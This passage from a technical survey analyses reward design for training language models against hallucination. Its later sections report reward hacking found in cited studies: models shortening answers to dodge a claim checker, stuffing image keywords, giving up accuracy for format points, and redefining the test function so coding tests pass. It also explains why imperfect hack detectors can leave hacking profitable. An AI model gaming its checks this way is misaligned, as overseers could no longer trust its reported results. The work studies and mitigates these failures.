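As with the probabilistic terminations for robots, this works only if the score that the multiplier shrinks is positive.

### Removing credit without paying for compliance

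Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, use a one-sided veto so that a model can't earn points just for avoiding a failure. They trained image generators partly on a model of human preferences. An audit of 205 failures found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text to images, and it drifted towards photorealism when the user asked for another style.

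A vision-language model checks each image for these failures. The trainer has already standardised the preference score, so that 0 is the average for the batch. The veto then changes the score z to

z' = z − v·max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if the checker finds a failure and 0 otherwise. An image with a failure and a preference score of +1.5 drops to 0, while one with a score of −0.5 stays there. Passing the check adds nothing. In the refund example, if the checker detects the invented record, the veto lowers that answer's total from −0.06 to −1.34 and moves it from second place to last.

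The table compares three ways of treating the detected failures. It gives each one's win rate against the original image generator on 1,000 prompts, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each column shows results for a different preference model used in training.

| Treatment of detected failures | Arena preference model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Separate reward for compliance | 52.6% | 41.9% |
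| One-sided veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |

The veto did much better than a separate reward for compliance, but no better than having no detectors. It did raise the share of the generator's wins that came from clean text, from 3% without the detectors to 9%. Averaging the weights of the two generators raised the win rates to 66.0% and 62.6%. Ban and colleagues trained with a single random seed and reported the best of five checkpoints from each run, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

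Standardisation may explain why the separate reward did so badly. If 5% of images fail and the trainer standardises compliance like the other scores, a pass scores +0.23 and a failure scores −4.36. The penalty for a failure then outweighs almost any difference in quality.

The veto depends on applying each check only to prompts where it is relevant. For example, photorealism is a failure if the user asked for a cartoon but not if they asked for a photograph. When Ban and colleagues ran the detectors on every prompt, the win rate with the Arena preference model fell to 55.9%.

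Under this design, a detected failure never gets a positive preference score, and avoiding a failure gets no bonus of its own. A failed output can still outrank others because it keeps its other scores, such as the one for including everything the prompt requested, and these can give it a positive advantage. Ensuring that every fabricated citation scores below every honest answer requires a stronger rule.

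### Setting a limit on the failure rate

All these designs leave the failure rate to emerge from the incentives. Constrained optimisation lets the designer set it directly, by maximising average quality while keeping the rate f at or below a limit d. Sun and colleagues' work on early termination starts from a constraint of this kind. A common method is to train on the reward

q − λ·F

where q is quality and F is 1 for a failed output and 0 otherwise. After each update, the trainer also adjusts the penalty λ:

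λ ← max(0, λ + η·(f − d))

The constant η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the policy's failure rate is above the limit and falls once it is below.

In the earlier comparison, a penalty below 3.1 favoured the bold policy, which fails 10% of the time, and a larger one favoured the cautious policy, which never fails. If the designer wants a failure rate of at most 2% and sets η to 1, the penalty λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.08 per update while the policy is bold, so it passes 3.1 after 39 updates. If the policy then becomes cautious, λ falls by 0.02 per update until it drops below 3.1 and favours the bold policy again. Over time, the policy is bold in about one update out of five, so the average failure rate is 2%. The average quality is 0.56 if failed outputs have a quality of 0.

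Unlike a hard gate, this method can guarantee a chosen failure rate, but only on average over many updates. In this example, training could stop when the policy is bold and fails 10% of the time, so the designer has to test the final model separately. A smoother policy that can mix the two behaviours would reduce the problem.

The limit also applies to measured failures. If the checker catches only 80% of failures, a measured rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. If it wrongly rejects 3% of sound outputs whatever the policy writes, the measured rate can never reach 2%, so the penalty keeps rising and increasingly hides differences in quality.

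Standard GRPO interferes with this method. As in the earlier groups of bold and cautious rollouts, the update can favour bold rollouts however large the penalty is, so λ could rise indefinitely without changing the policy's behaviour. The trainer can avoid this by dropping the division by the standard deviation, or by normalising failures separately and then multiplying by λ.

### Putting failure before quality

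Lexicographic ordering compares two options on the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break a tie, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. Applied to individual outputs, it ranks every output that passes the check above every output that fails, and orders each group by quality.

If the check looks for invented records, the correct refund answer ranks first, the nearly correct one second and the invented one last. A trainer can turn these ranks into rewards of 2, 1 and 0, which give GRPO advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Ranking needs no penalty weight and keeps passing answers distinct, whereas a large penalty would compress the differences between them. But ranks discard the size of each difference, so a trivial difference in quality can affect the reward as much as a fabrication.

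The designer also has to treat all failures as tied. Otherwise, when every output in a group fails, training would reinforce the best-written fabrication, as it does under a weighted sum.

The ordering is stricter when applied to whole policies, because the policy with the lower failure rate always ranks higher, however large the difference in quality. No fixed penalty can guarantee this.

This can produce a useless model. If declining to answer never counts as a failure, a policy that declines every question ranks above one that answers well but invents a record once in a million attempts. Failure rates are also hard to compare from samples. A developer would need roughly 80,000 outputs from each policy to tell a failure rate of 1.0% from one of 1.1%, and with fewer, chance would often decide which policy ranked higher.

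A tolerance makes lexicographic ordering usable. If the designer treats all failure rates up to 2% as equal, the ordering selects the highest-quality policy within that limit, as constrained optimisation would. If no policy can meet the limit, the constrained problem has no solution, but the lexicographic rule still selects the policy with the fewest failures.

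## Do all-or-nothing rewards reduce hallucination?

An all-or-nothing reward has two values, one for outputs that pass the check and one for all others. In published experiments, these rewards cut hallucination sharply when "I don't know" counted as a pass. When it counted as a failure, the models stopped abstaining, and they gave more wrong answers than before training when they had no documents to consult. All-or-nothing rewards also shortened long answers, in some cases by removing correct claims along with false ones.

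### Paying only for answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on prompts that call for checkable facts, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They saved up to ten web pages for each prompt in advance. During training, a search program picked the eight most relevant passages from these pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared them with the whole response. The reward was 0 if Qwen3-32B found a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

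A claim passes the check if the passages neither support nor contradict it, and "I don't know" also passes. The check is therefore looser than Chen and colleagues' description of this as a reward for output that is entirely correct.

The main graded alternative was VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and scores the share that the retrieved passages support. Another baseline used a language model's rating of general quality. For long answers, which are biographies and descriptions of people, places and things, the table gives the share of claims that are wrong. Short answers respond to questions from two sets, PopQA and GPQA, and the model is told to say "I don't know" when uncertain. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge how helpful the responses are, and the last column averages ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

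| Model and reward | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| General quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| 4 billion, before training | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
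| All-or-nothing | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best on both kinds of hallucination without much loss of general ability. With the larger model, it led VeriScore on long answers by only 3.1 points, almost all from biographies. On the other set of long answers, the two rewards were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%.

The binary reward's lead is much larger on short answers, but this may have little to do with all-or-nothing scoring. The binary reward gives "I don't know" the full score of 1. VeriScore is calculated as a share of an answer's claims, and an abstention contains none, so the two rewards may have treated abstention differently.

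The drop in AlpacaEval under VeriScore also depends on when training stopped. Chen and colleagues planned to stop a run once the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, and they ended VeriScore training at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000. The checkpoint they report had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. An earlier checkpoint might have kept more quality but removed fewer errors.

Further experiments changed the scoring. In the closest comparison, the same verifier read the same passages but gave a rating from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier rated more highly. However, the rating measured the verifier's confidence that the response had no errors, so it didn't give credit for partly correct responses. When the reward was the share of claims that the passages didn't contradict, the model padded its responses with true but less relevant statements. Under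 an all-or-nothing reward, a response that contains a contradiction scores zero even if it is padded with true statements.

A second team found much less difference between all-or-nothing and graded rewards. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 if every claim in a long answer was supported and 0 otherwise, then with a reward equal to the share of supported claims. The graded reward did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims, and its advantage on whole responses was smaller still. Both teams greatly reduced hallucination with all-or-nothing rewards, but they disagree on whether graded rewards work as well.

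### When abstaining counts as a failure

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards that differ only in how they score abstention. Both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The two-valued reward also gives −1 for "I don't know", while the three-valued reward gives 0. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets.

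| Model and setting | Reward | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved documents | Before training | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| | Two-valued | 47.7% | 52.2% |
| | Three-valued | 18.8% | 44.4% |
| Llama, from memory | Before training | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| | Two-valued | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| | Three-valued | 20.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen, from memory | Before training | 61.4% | 22.7% |
| | Two-valued | 70.6% | 28.6% |
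| | Three-valued | 12.9% | 18.6% |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers in every case. But when the models answered from memory, it raised the share of wrong answers by about 10 percentage points, because they began guessing instead of abstaining. When Llama answered from memory, its share of correct answers was 5.7 points lower with the three-valued reward than with the two-valued one, and its share of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower.

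The binary retrieval-augmented reward also has only two values, but it reduced wrong answers because it counts abstention as a pass. The designer of a pass-or-fail reward therefore has to decide whether "I don't know" should pass.

### How sure a model must be before answering pays

The threshold for adding a claim to an answer also applies to answering at all. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, answering pays when the probability q of being right satisfies

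q > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and abstaining earns 0. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above 50% for λ = 1, or above 90% for λ = 9. If abstaining earns a instead of 0, the threshold is (a + λ)/(1 + λ).

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this rule to explain why models still hallucinate after training. The usual grading gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so λ and a are both zero. The threshold is then zero, and a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Their argument is about grading that counts abstentions as failures, so it doesn't apply to a two-valued reward that counts them as passes.

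Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, which is the same formula solved for the penalty. For a target of 75% it gives 3, although the paper lists 2, which corresponds to a target of 67%. Stating the target lets one model adapt to different stakes, whereas with an unstated penalty it has to settle on a single level of caution. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), also includes the idea and calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations.

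Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, which tests the threshold. The table shows the results on CRAG with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Abstains | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

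Abstention rises with the threshold, as the formula predicts, but the model also gives up more correct answers. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct ones by only 1.1. Raising it to +0.5 cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct ones by another 6.1, so most of the answers the model gave up at that stage would have been right.

Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining. But their main score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, weights correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions exactly as the 0 reward does. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score 51.6 points and the model trained with 0 would score 49.2.

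#### How GRPO moves the threshold

The formula assumes that training follows the average reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of each group, which pulls the threshold towards 50%. In a group of four with two abstentions, two answers and a penalty of 9, the two answers have a combined advantage of +2 if both are right, −0.98 if one is right, and −2 if both are wrong. The average combined advantage is zero at a confidence of about 62%, so the threshold is well below the 90% given by the formula. Increasing the penalty can't raise the threshold in such a group above about 63%.

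The same effect raises low thresholds. Wang and colleagues gave 1 for an exact match on short questions, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. Among properly formatted responses, answering should have a higher expected reward than refusing when confidence is above 10%. In a group of two answers and two refusals, GRPO raises that threshold to about 38%. When no rollout in a group is right, the standard deviation is so small that a reward of 0.1 for refusing affects the update as much as a reward of 1 would.

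This may help explain why their models learned caution first. In the training run they describe for Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, the share of wrong answers fell steeply before step 40, while accuracy rose significantly only later. Before training, their other model, Qwen3-4B, got 2.7% of questions right and 70.6% wrong on SimpleQA, a hard factual test. After training, it got 1.8% right and 13.0% wrong, and left the other 85% unanswered. On the easier TriviaQA, its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, while wrong ones fell from 65.9% to 28.9%.

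#### Why the binary reward didn't teach models to refuse everything

The binary retrieval-augmented reward pays 1 for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know", so its threshold is 100%. On reward alone, a model should abstain whenever it has any doubt. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy gives each response y the probability

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

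where π_ref is the original model and r(y) is the reward. Every passing response gains the same factor, so passing responses keep their original probabilities relative to each other. With β at 0.001, failing responses practically disappear.

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 5% of the time and is wrong the other 75% of the time. The best policy would be right 80% of the time and abstain 20% of the time. The best policy would always abstain on a question that the original model never gets right. A real model can't match this policy exactly on new questions, because it would have to know which of its answers are wrong, but its results move in the same direction.

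On PopQA, wrong answers from the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. Abstentions rose from about 8% to 55%, and correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and correct ones from about 49% to 44%. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are percentage-point drops; the relative reductions are 62% and 43%. When Chen and colleagues told the trained model to guess every time, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

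#### What else abstention depends on

A checker that wrongly rejects correct answers pushes the model toward abstaining, because correct answers earn less reward on average. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Its hallucination rate of 3.6% would look like a success if reported alone.

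Whether a model abstains also depends on whether the prompt allows it. Wang and colleagues trained one model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know", then removed the instruction from every test prompt. The model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The short-answer results for the binary reward also come from prompts with such an instruction, so they may overstate how often the model would abstain in ordinary use.

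### Why long answers get shorter

In a long answer, the model can also avoid errors by making fewer claims. Suppose each claim is right with probability p, independently of the others. A fully correct answer with n claims is worth n, and any error reduces the value to zero. The expected value is then

n · p^n

Its derivative is p^n·(1 + n·ln p), which is zero at

n = −1 / ln p

Expected reward peaks at about 19 claims when accuracy is 95% per claim, and at about 9 when it is 90%. The probability of passing at the peak is always 1/e, or 37%, so responses of the best length still fail the gate more often than they pass. If a failure receives a penalty of λ instead of zero reward, with λ measured in correct claims, the peak moves down by λ claims. At 90% accuracy, a penalty equal to the reward for five correct claims would reduce the best length from about 9 claims to about 4.

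Real claims differ in how certain they are. If an answer already has m claims, adding another raises its expected value only if the new claim is right with probability above

m / (m + 1)

The tenth claim therefore has to be more than 90% certain to be worth including, and the twentieth more than 95%. If each claim instead scores +1 or −1, the threshold stays at 50% however long the answer is.

The table compares measured lengths with the peak predicted from the accuracy of claims before training. FACTS Grounding tests answers about a supplied document, LongFact tests long factual answers from memory, and FactScore tests biographies. The last row comes from the binary retrieval-augmented reward. The other rows come from Wang and colleagues, who used the version of their method that also checks a summary of the model's reasoning.

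| Test and model | Claims correct before | Predicted best length | Measured length, before → after | Correct claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, Qwen3-4B | 83.6% | 5.6 | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B | 85.2% | 6.2 | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| LongFact, Qwen3-4B | 89.9% | 9.4 | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| LongFact, MiMo-7B | 84.7% | 6.0 | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
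| FactScore, Qwen3-4B | 28.7% | 1 | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| FactScore, MiMo-7B | 19.1% | 1 | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 29.3% | 1 | 30.0 → 13.6 | 8.8 → 8.6 |

Every model started above the predicted length and wrote less after training. On FACTS Grounding, the final lengths were close to the prediction. On biographies, the formula predicts one claim, but the trained models still made 8 to 14.

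One reason for the gap is that p has the same value for every claim. If all claims were equally uncertain, cutting some would leave accuracy unchanged, but accuracy rose in every row. On biographies, Qwen3-8B dropped about 16 claims, nearly all of them wrong, and accuracy rose from 29% to 63%. The rule for adding a claim allows for dropping the least certain claims, but at 63% accuracy it would still stop well before 13 claims.

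The rewards in these studies also don't grow with the number of claims. The binary reward is 1 for any response without a contradiction, so its expected value is p^n, which is highest when the response makes no claims. Here too, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in that direction. When Chen and colleagues tried a penalty strength of 0.001, one model earned its reward with very short, uninformative responses, and raising the strength to 0.003 prevented this. They don't name the model, but it was probably the smaller one, because their main experiments used 0.003 for the smaller model and 0.001 for the larger one.

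Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and used a small deduction for thin answers. Their reward for a long answer is

R = claims − 0.2·format − 0.2·thinness

Here "claims" is 1 if the source supports every claim and 0 otherwise, "format" is 1 for garbled or repetitive text, and "thinness" is 1 for a bare answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information and 0 for a rich one. A fully supported answer scores at least 0.6 and any other answer scores at most 0, so the deductions never rank a failure above a pass. They do rank failures against each other, so when every answer in a group contains an unsupported claim, the update favours the richest one.

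The deduction also limits how much risk is worth taking for a richer answer. Moving from a bare answer to a rich one gains 0.2, so it raises the expected reward only if the chance of passing falls by less than 20 points. At 95% accuracy per claim, going from 4 claims to 12 lowers that chance by 27 points, from 81% to 54%, so the bare answer scores better on average.

Wang and colleagues tried two stronger incentives for detail. The first gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This barely changed the number of claims, perhaps because the judge preferred the shorter, more accurate answers. The second rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, which made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

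The last column of the table shows how the shorter answers affected the number of correct claims. The models lost few correct claims when most of their claims were wrong to begin with, and Qwen3-4B even gained some on FactScore. But when most claims were already right, as on FACTS Grounding, removing the remaining errors also removed roughly half of the correct claims.

Scores for whole answers can hide this loss. Wang and colleagues count a long-form answer with no claims as correct, and their trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of FactScore questions. These refusals account for a large part of the rise in fully correct answers on that test, from 5.0% to 44.2%.

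### Graded rewards aimed at the same problem

Graded rewards, such as FaithRL's step-by-step faithfulness scores, have also reduced hallucination. But the experiments use different models, tasks and measures, so comparing their percentages with the all-or-nothing results doesn't show which approach works better. Two other examples show how graded rewards can help when checking takes a lot of resources or almost every output fails.

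Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) takes its reward from probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. One probe finds factual claims and another predicts whether each is false. The model then corrects or retracts the flagged claims, and other probes score those repairs. The probes learned from labels that Gemini 2.5 produced with web search. During reinforcement learning, they read a frozen copy of the model, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations.

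On 999 held-out prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations in Gemma 3 12B by 58%. This system uses probes to monitor the model's output during use and chooses among 32 candidate repairs. About 35 points of the reduction came from placing repairs in the text, which helped the model avoid later errors, and 12.5 points came from the repairs themselves. Only 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place. Having repairs in the text also reduced later errors in the original model, lowering hallucinations by 24.9% before any reinforcement learning.

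The probe's low cost is a clearer advantage. Goodfire trained for about 360 steps for roughly $2,500, and estimates that the same budget would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge. An all-or-nothing reward could also use a probe's score, so the saving doesn't depend on the reward being graded.

The student project by Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to cite medical papers that exist. A program looked up each reference in two academic indexes, and the reward was

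R = (valid − 2·invalid) / N − 0.1·(share of sentences without a citation)

where N is the number of references. An answer with no references scored −1. After 750 steps, the share of fabricated references had fallen from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the model produced 71% more real references on the same questions. Further training pushed the rate back up to 79.7%. The test had only 40 questions with four answers each, and Goyal picked the best checkpoint using those same questions. The reward also ignored relevance, and on at least one niche question the model drifted towards famous papers on other topics.

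Goyal gave answers without references a score of −1 so that the model couldn't avoid penalties by citing nothing, but that score is too high to prevent this. Ignoring the small deduction for uncited sentences, an answer with references scores above −1 only if more than a third of them are real. Even at the best checkpoint, only 23% were real and the average reward was −1.31, so the model would have scored higher by leaving out every reference. It still cited about eight per answer, possibly because it rarely produced answers without references for GRPO to reinforce.

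An all-or-nothing reward would have worked poorly here. An answer with only real references scores at least 0.9, and before training only 1.9% of the test answers had any positive score. A strict gate requiring every reference to be real would therefore have passed no more than about 2% of answers with references, and at least 93% of groups of four would have contained no passing answer. The graded reward could still score an answer with two real references differently from one with none.

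## How do models pass a gate without doing what it was meant to secure?

A gate blocks one way of earning reward, and training then favours the outputs that pass most easily. If a gate on the refund agent checks only that cited records exist, the agent can pass by finding and citing the right record, by citing the same real record in every answer, or by citing no records. All three pass the gate, so only the other reward terms can distinguish between them.

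Shortcuts make up a larger share of passing answers on hard questions. The best policy under a KL penalty keeps passing answers in the same proportions as the original model. If the original model passes honestly in 20% of attempts and by a shortcut in 1%, shortcuts will make up about 5% of the passing answers. If it passes honestly in only 0.5% of attempts, the same shortcut will make up 67%. A shortcut that works on every question also earns reward on every question, so the policy can learn it faster than a skill it has to apply differently each time.

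Random checker errors do not create a shortcut, because nothing the model writes makes them more likely. Consistent errors do.

### A medical checker and very short answers

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained agents to search medical texts and answer health questions. A checker splits each answer into claims and labels each claim as supported by the retrieved passages, contradicted by them, or neutral. The reward is

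R = b·(1 + φ) + P

The base score b combines exact match, word overlap with a doctor's answer (F1) and a length score. The checker scores each claim +1 if supported, 0 if neutral and −1.5 if contradicted, then weights each score by its confidence. φ is the average of these weighted scores. P is a penalty for missing answer tags or an answer under 50 characters. The checkers therefore served as graded process rewards rather than gates.

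The table compares four checkers with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. BERTScore measures how close an answer's meaning is to the doctor's.

| Checker used in training | Claims supported | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |
| Medical language model, scored by its word probabilities | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Small medical classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4o-mini to split claims, medical model to label them | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
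| GPT-4o-mini for both | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

The medical language model labelled 97–99% of claims neutral, which put φ close to zero for every answer, so the checker added no learning signal. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of the same policy's claims to be supported, so the answers themselves were not the problem. One cause may have been truncating the retrieved passages to 256 tokens. Raising the limit to 768 increased the share of supported claims to 35.7% in one test, but the paper also lists a checkpoint with the longer passages that stayed at 0%.

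A checker like this would do more damage in a gate than in Ji and colleagues' reward, where word overlap and length could still rank the answers. If the gate required support, every answer would fail, and word overlap and length could no longer rank them. If the gate rejected only contradictions, nearly every answer would pass.

GPT-4o-mini gave a strong signal, but the policy learned to exploit it. Average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130, because an answer with fewer claims gives the checker fewer to contradict. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model wrote one sentence saying that it may not and advising against eating them. The checker marked the single claim as supported.

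Ji and colleagues then added the penalty for short answers, which brought the average answer length back to 216 characters, but 98% of answers came without a search. A bonus of 0.1 for searching raised the share of answers with a search to 96.6%, but the average length dropped again, to 141 characters. Next they limited searches, checks and turns according to each question's difficulty. In that version, 64.4% of answers were in Chinese, although all the training data was in English. Retraining with an instruction to respond in English removed the Chinese answers.

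The paper describes this as a cascade in which each fix exposes the next shortcut, but its training curves suggest that the fixes did not trigger the shortcuts. In the run without any fixes, answers shortened at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110 and non-English text appeared at about step 140.

The base score was meant to stop support from replacing correctness, but most of it came from reaching 80 characters, which helps explain why short answers were rewarded. Exact matches are unlikely when answers run to 200–400 characters and the references to more than 500. Without an exact match, an answer with an F1 of 0.20 has a base score of 0.217, of which 0.167 is for length. With φ at 0.5, it earns 0.325. A shorter answer with half the word overlap but full support earns 0.383.

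Ji and colleagues have thin evidence for their conclusion that a moderate signal trains better answers than a strong one. With one training run each, the classifier led GPT-4o-mini by 0.009 on BERTScore, and the checker that gave no signal did as well as the classifier. In another test, the policy scored 0.576 when they set the weight on φ to zero but left the checker running, while a comparable run with the all-neutral checker scored 0.605. Neither policy received any useful reward from its checker, so something else, possibly chance, can produce gaps of 0.03.

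The other two base models complicate the conclusion further. The classifier marked 85.3% of Qwen3-4B's claims as supported, as strong a signal as GPT-4o-mini gave on the first model, yet the answers stayed well formed. When trained with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B kept the required answer tags in only half its answers. The medical language model again found no support for Llama's claims. The paper's tables give conflicting Qwen3-4B results for two of the checkers.

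Some of these shortcuts would work even better under a gate. Averaging already favoured short answers, and a gate that fails an answer for one bad claim favours them more strongly, even with a perfect checker. A model that avoids searching can pass a gate that rejects only contradictions, because its answer cannot contradict passages it never retrieved, but it would fail a gate that requires support. A gate also needs a default verdict for text that its checker was not built to judge, such as the Chinese answers, and failing that text is safer.

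### Rewarding format alone

When a model is rewarded for passing a check, it can learn to pass without solving the task. In a small experiment from 2026, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters trained on 100 grade-school mathematics problems and was rewarded only for putting its answer inside tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the accuracy was gone by step 20.

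Under this reward, a wrong answer inside tags scores 1 and a right answer without tags scores 0, so the update makes the right answer less probable. Once every answer has tags, all the rewards are equal and the update does nothing to restore accuracy. A second run weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, so a right answer without tags outscored a wrong one with them. Accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and format from 0.390 to 0.838.

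The experiment used one run per reward. It also took the last number in each response as the answer, so a change in layout could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

For a gate, the lesson concerns the gap between failing and passing with nothing else to offer. Call that gap g. Under GRPO, it makes no difference whether the gap comes from a bonus for passing or a penalty for failing. An empty output that always passes earns g more than a failure. A serious attempt that passes with probability p, and then adds quality q, earns p·(g + q) more on average. The serious attempt is worth more when

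g < p·q / (1 − p)

When q is 1, the gap has to stay below 2.33 if serious attempts pass 70% of the time, and below 0.43 if they pass 30% of the time.

Setting g, the reward for merely passing the gate, to zero removes the incentive to write empty answers. However, the reward then doesn't help the policy learn the format while all its answers are wrong. A designer who wants the policy to abstain also has to reward abstention specifically.

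### Crediting evidence by keyword

A cheap check on evidence can also make a reward easier to exploit. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depends only on whether the model answered or refused. An answer-aware version adds credit for words that match a reference answer. An evidence-aware version then compares the response with a list of what the image shows, about 19 items on average. It adds

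0.75·√(share of listed items mentioned) − 1.6·(share of content words found in neither the list nor the reference)

These rewards are weighted sums rather than gates, and a model can easily raise them by naming objects. If the list has 19 items, mentioning one adds 0.17, while the length penalty subtracts only 0.01 per word. Adding listed words also reduces the penalty for unsupported ones. If four of ten content words are unsupported, the penalty is 0.64, and adding ten listed words halves it to 0.32.

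The table gives the share of responses that a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, classified as reward hacking.

| Model size | Answer or refusal only | With answer matching | With keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The keyword check raised the hacking rate at every model size. Each increase was only 7 to 11 of the 320 test responses, so the fact that the rate rose at every size is better evidence than any single increase. On a test set that included borderline cases, the smallest model's rate rose more, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

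Yao and colleagues think the models learned to mention objects without using them in the answer. Their measure does not test this directly, because the evaluating model's instructions covered generic answers, needless refusals and short templates but did not mention lists of objects.

Hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a model judge replaced keyword matching for checking the evidence. Yao and colleagues attribute the drop to the more reliable checker, but the task had also changed, from safety questions to questions about charts. The same model both supplied the training reward and evaluated the result, which could make the result look better than it was. They recommend semantic checks or hard gates for visual evidence but did not test a gate. A gate that only required a response to name a listed object would be as easy to satisfy as the weighted sum.

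### Penalising what a detector flags

A developer who knows about a loophole can train a detector for it and penalize whatever the detector flags. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) compares such interventions on coding problems and on medical conversations where the reward is partly for agreeing with the patient. Models trained with the best interventions performed as well as models trained without the loophole and showed no significant increase in hacking.

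*Steering RL Training*, a write-up from December 2025, describes training Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a reward of 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for the right format. The model could define the function that ran the tests, and without any intervention, the trained models exploited this in 79% of test responses. The project compared a penalty, which subtracts 3 points from a flagged rollout, with screening, which leaves flagged rollouts out of the update. Under the penalty, a flagged hack keeps only its 0.5 for format, so the penalty works like a score gate on the points for passing.

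With a perfect detector, hacking was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening. A probe reading the model's activations was about 80% accurate during training, and penalising what it flagged also kept hacking at 0%. With a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, hacking averaged 15% because the model learned to hack in one of the three runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, caught 85–95% of the hacks but was only about 50% accurate overall. The model still learned to hack in two of the three runs that screened out the rollouts Haiku flagged. Across all the detectors, hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run.

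The failed penalty run shows why catching most hacks may not be enough. With 90% accuracy, a hack earns 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. That is more than the 0.5 earned by a wrong answer in the right format, so the update can still favour hacking. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns an average of 0.5 + 3p, minus 0.3 for false flags. It beats hacking only if p is above 20%, which is about how often the model solved the training problems at the start.

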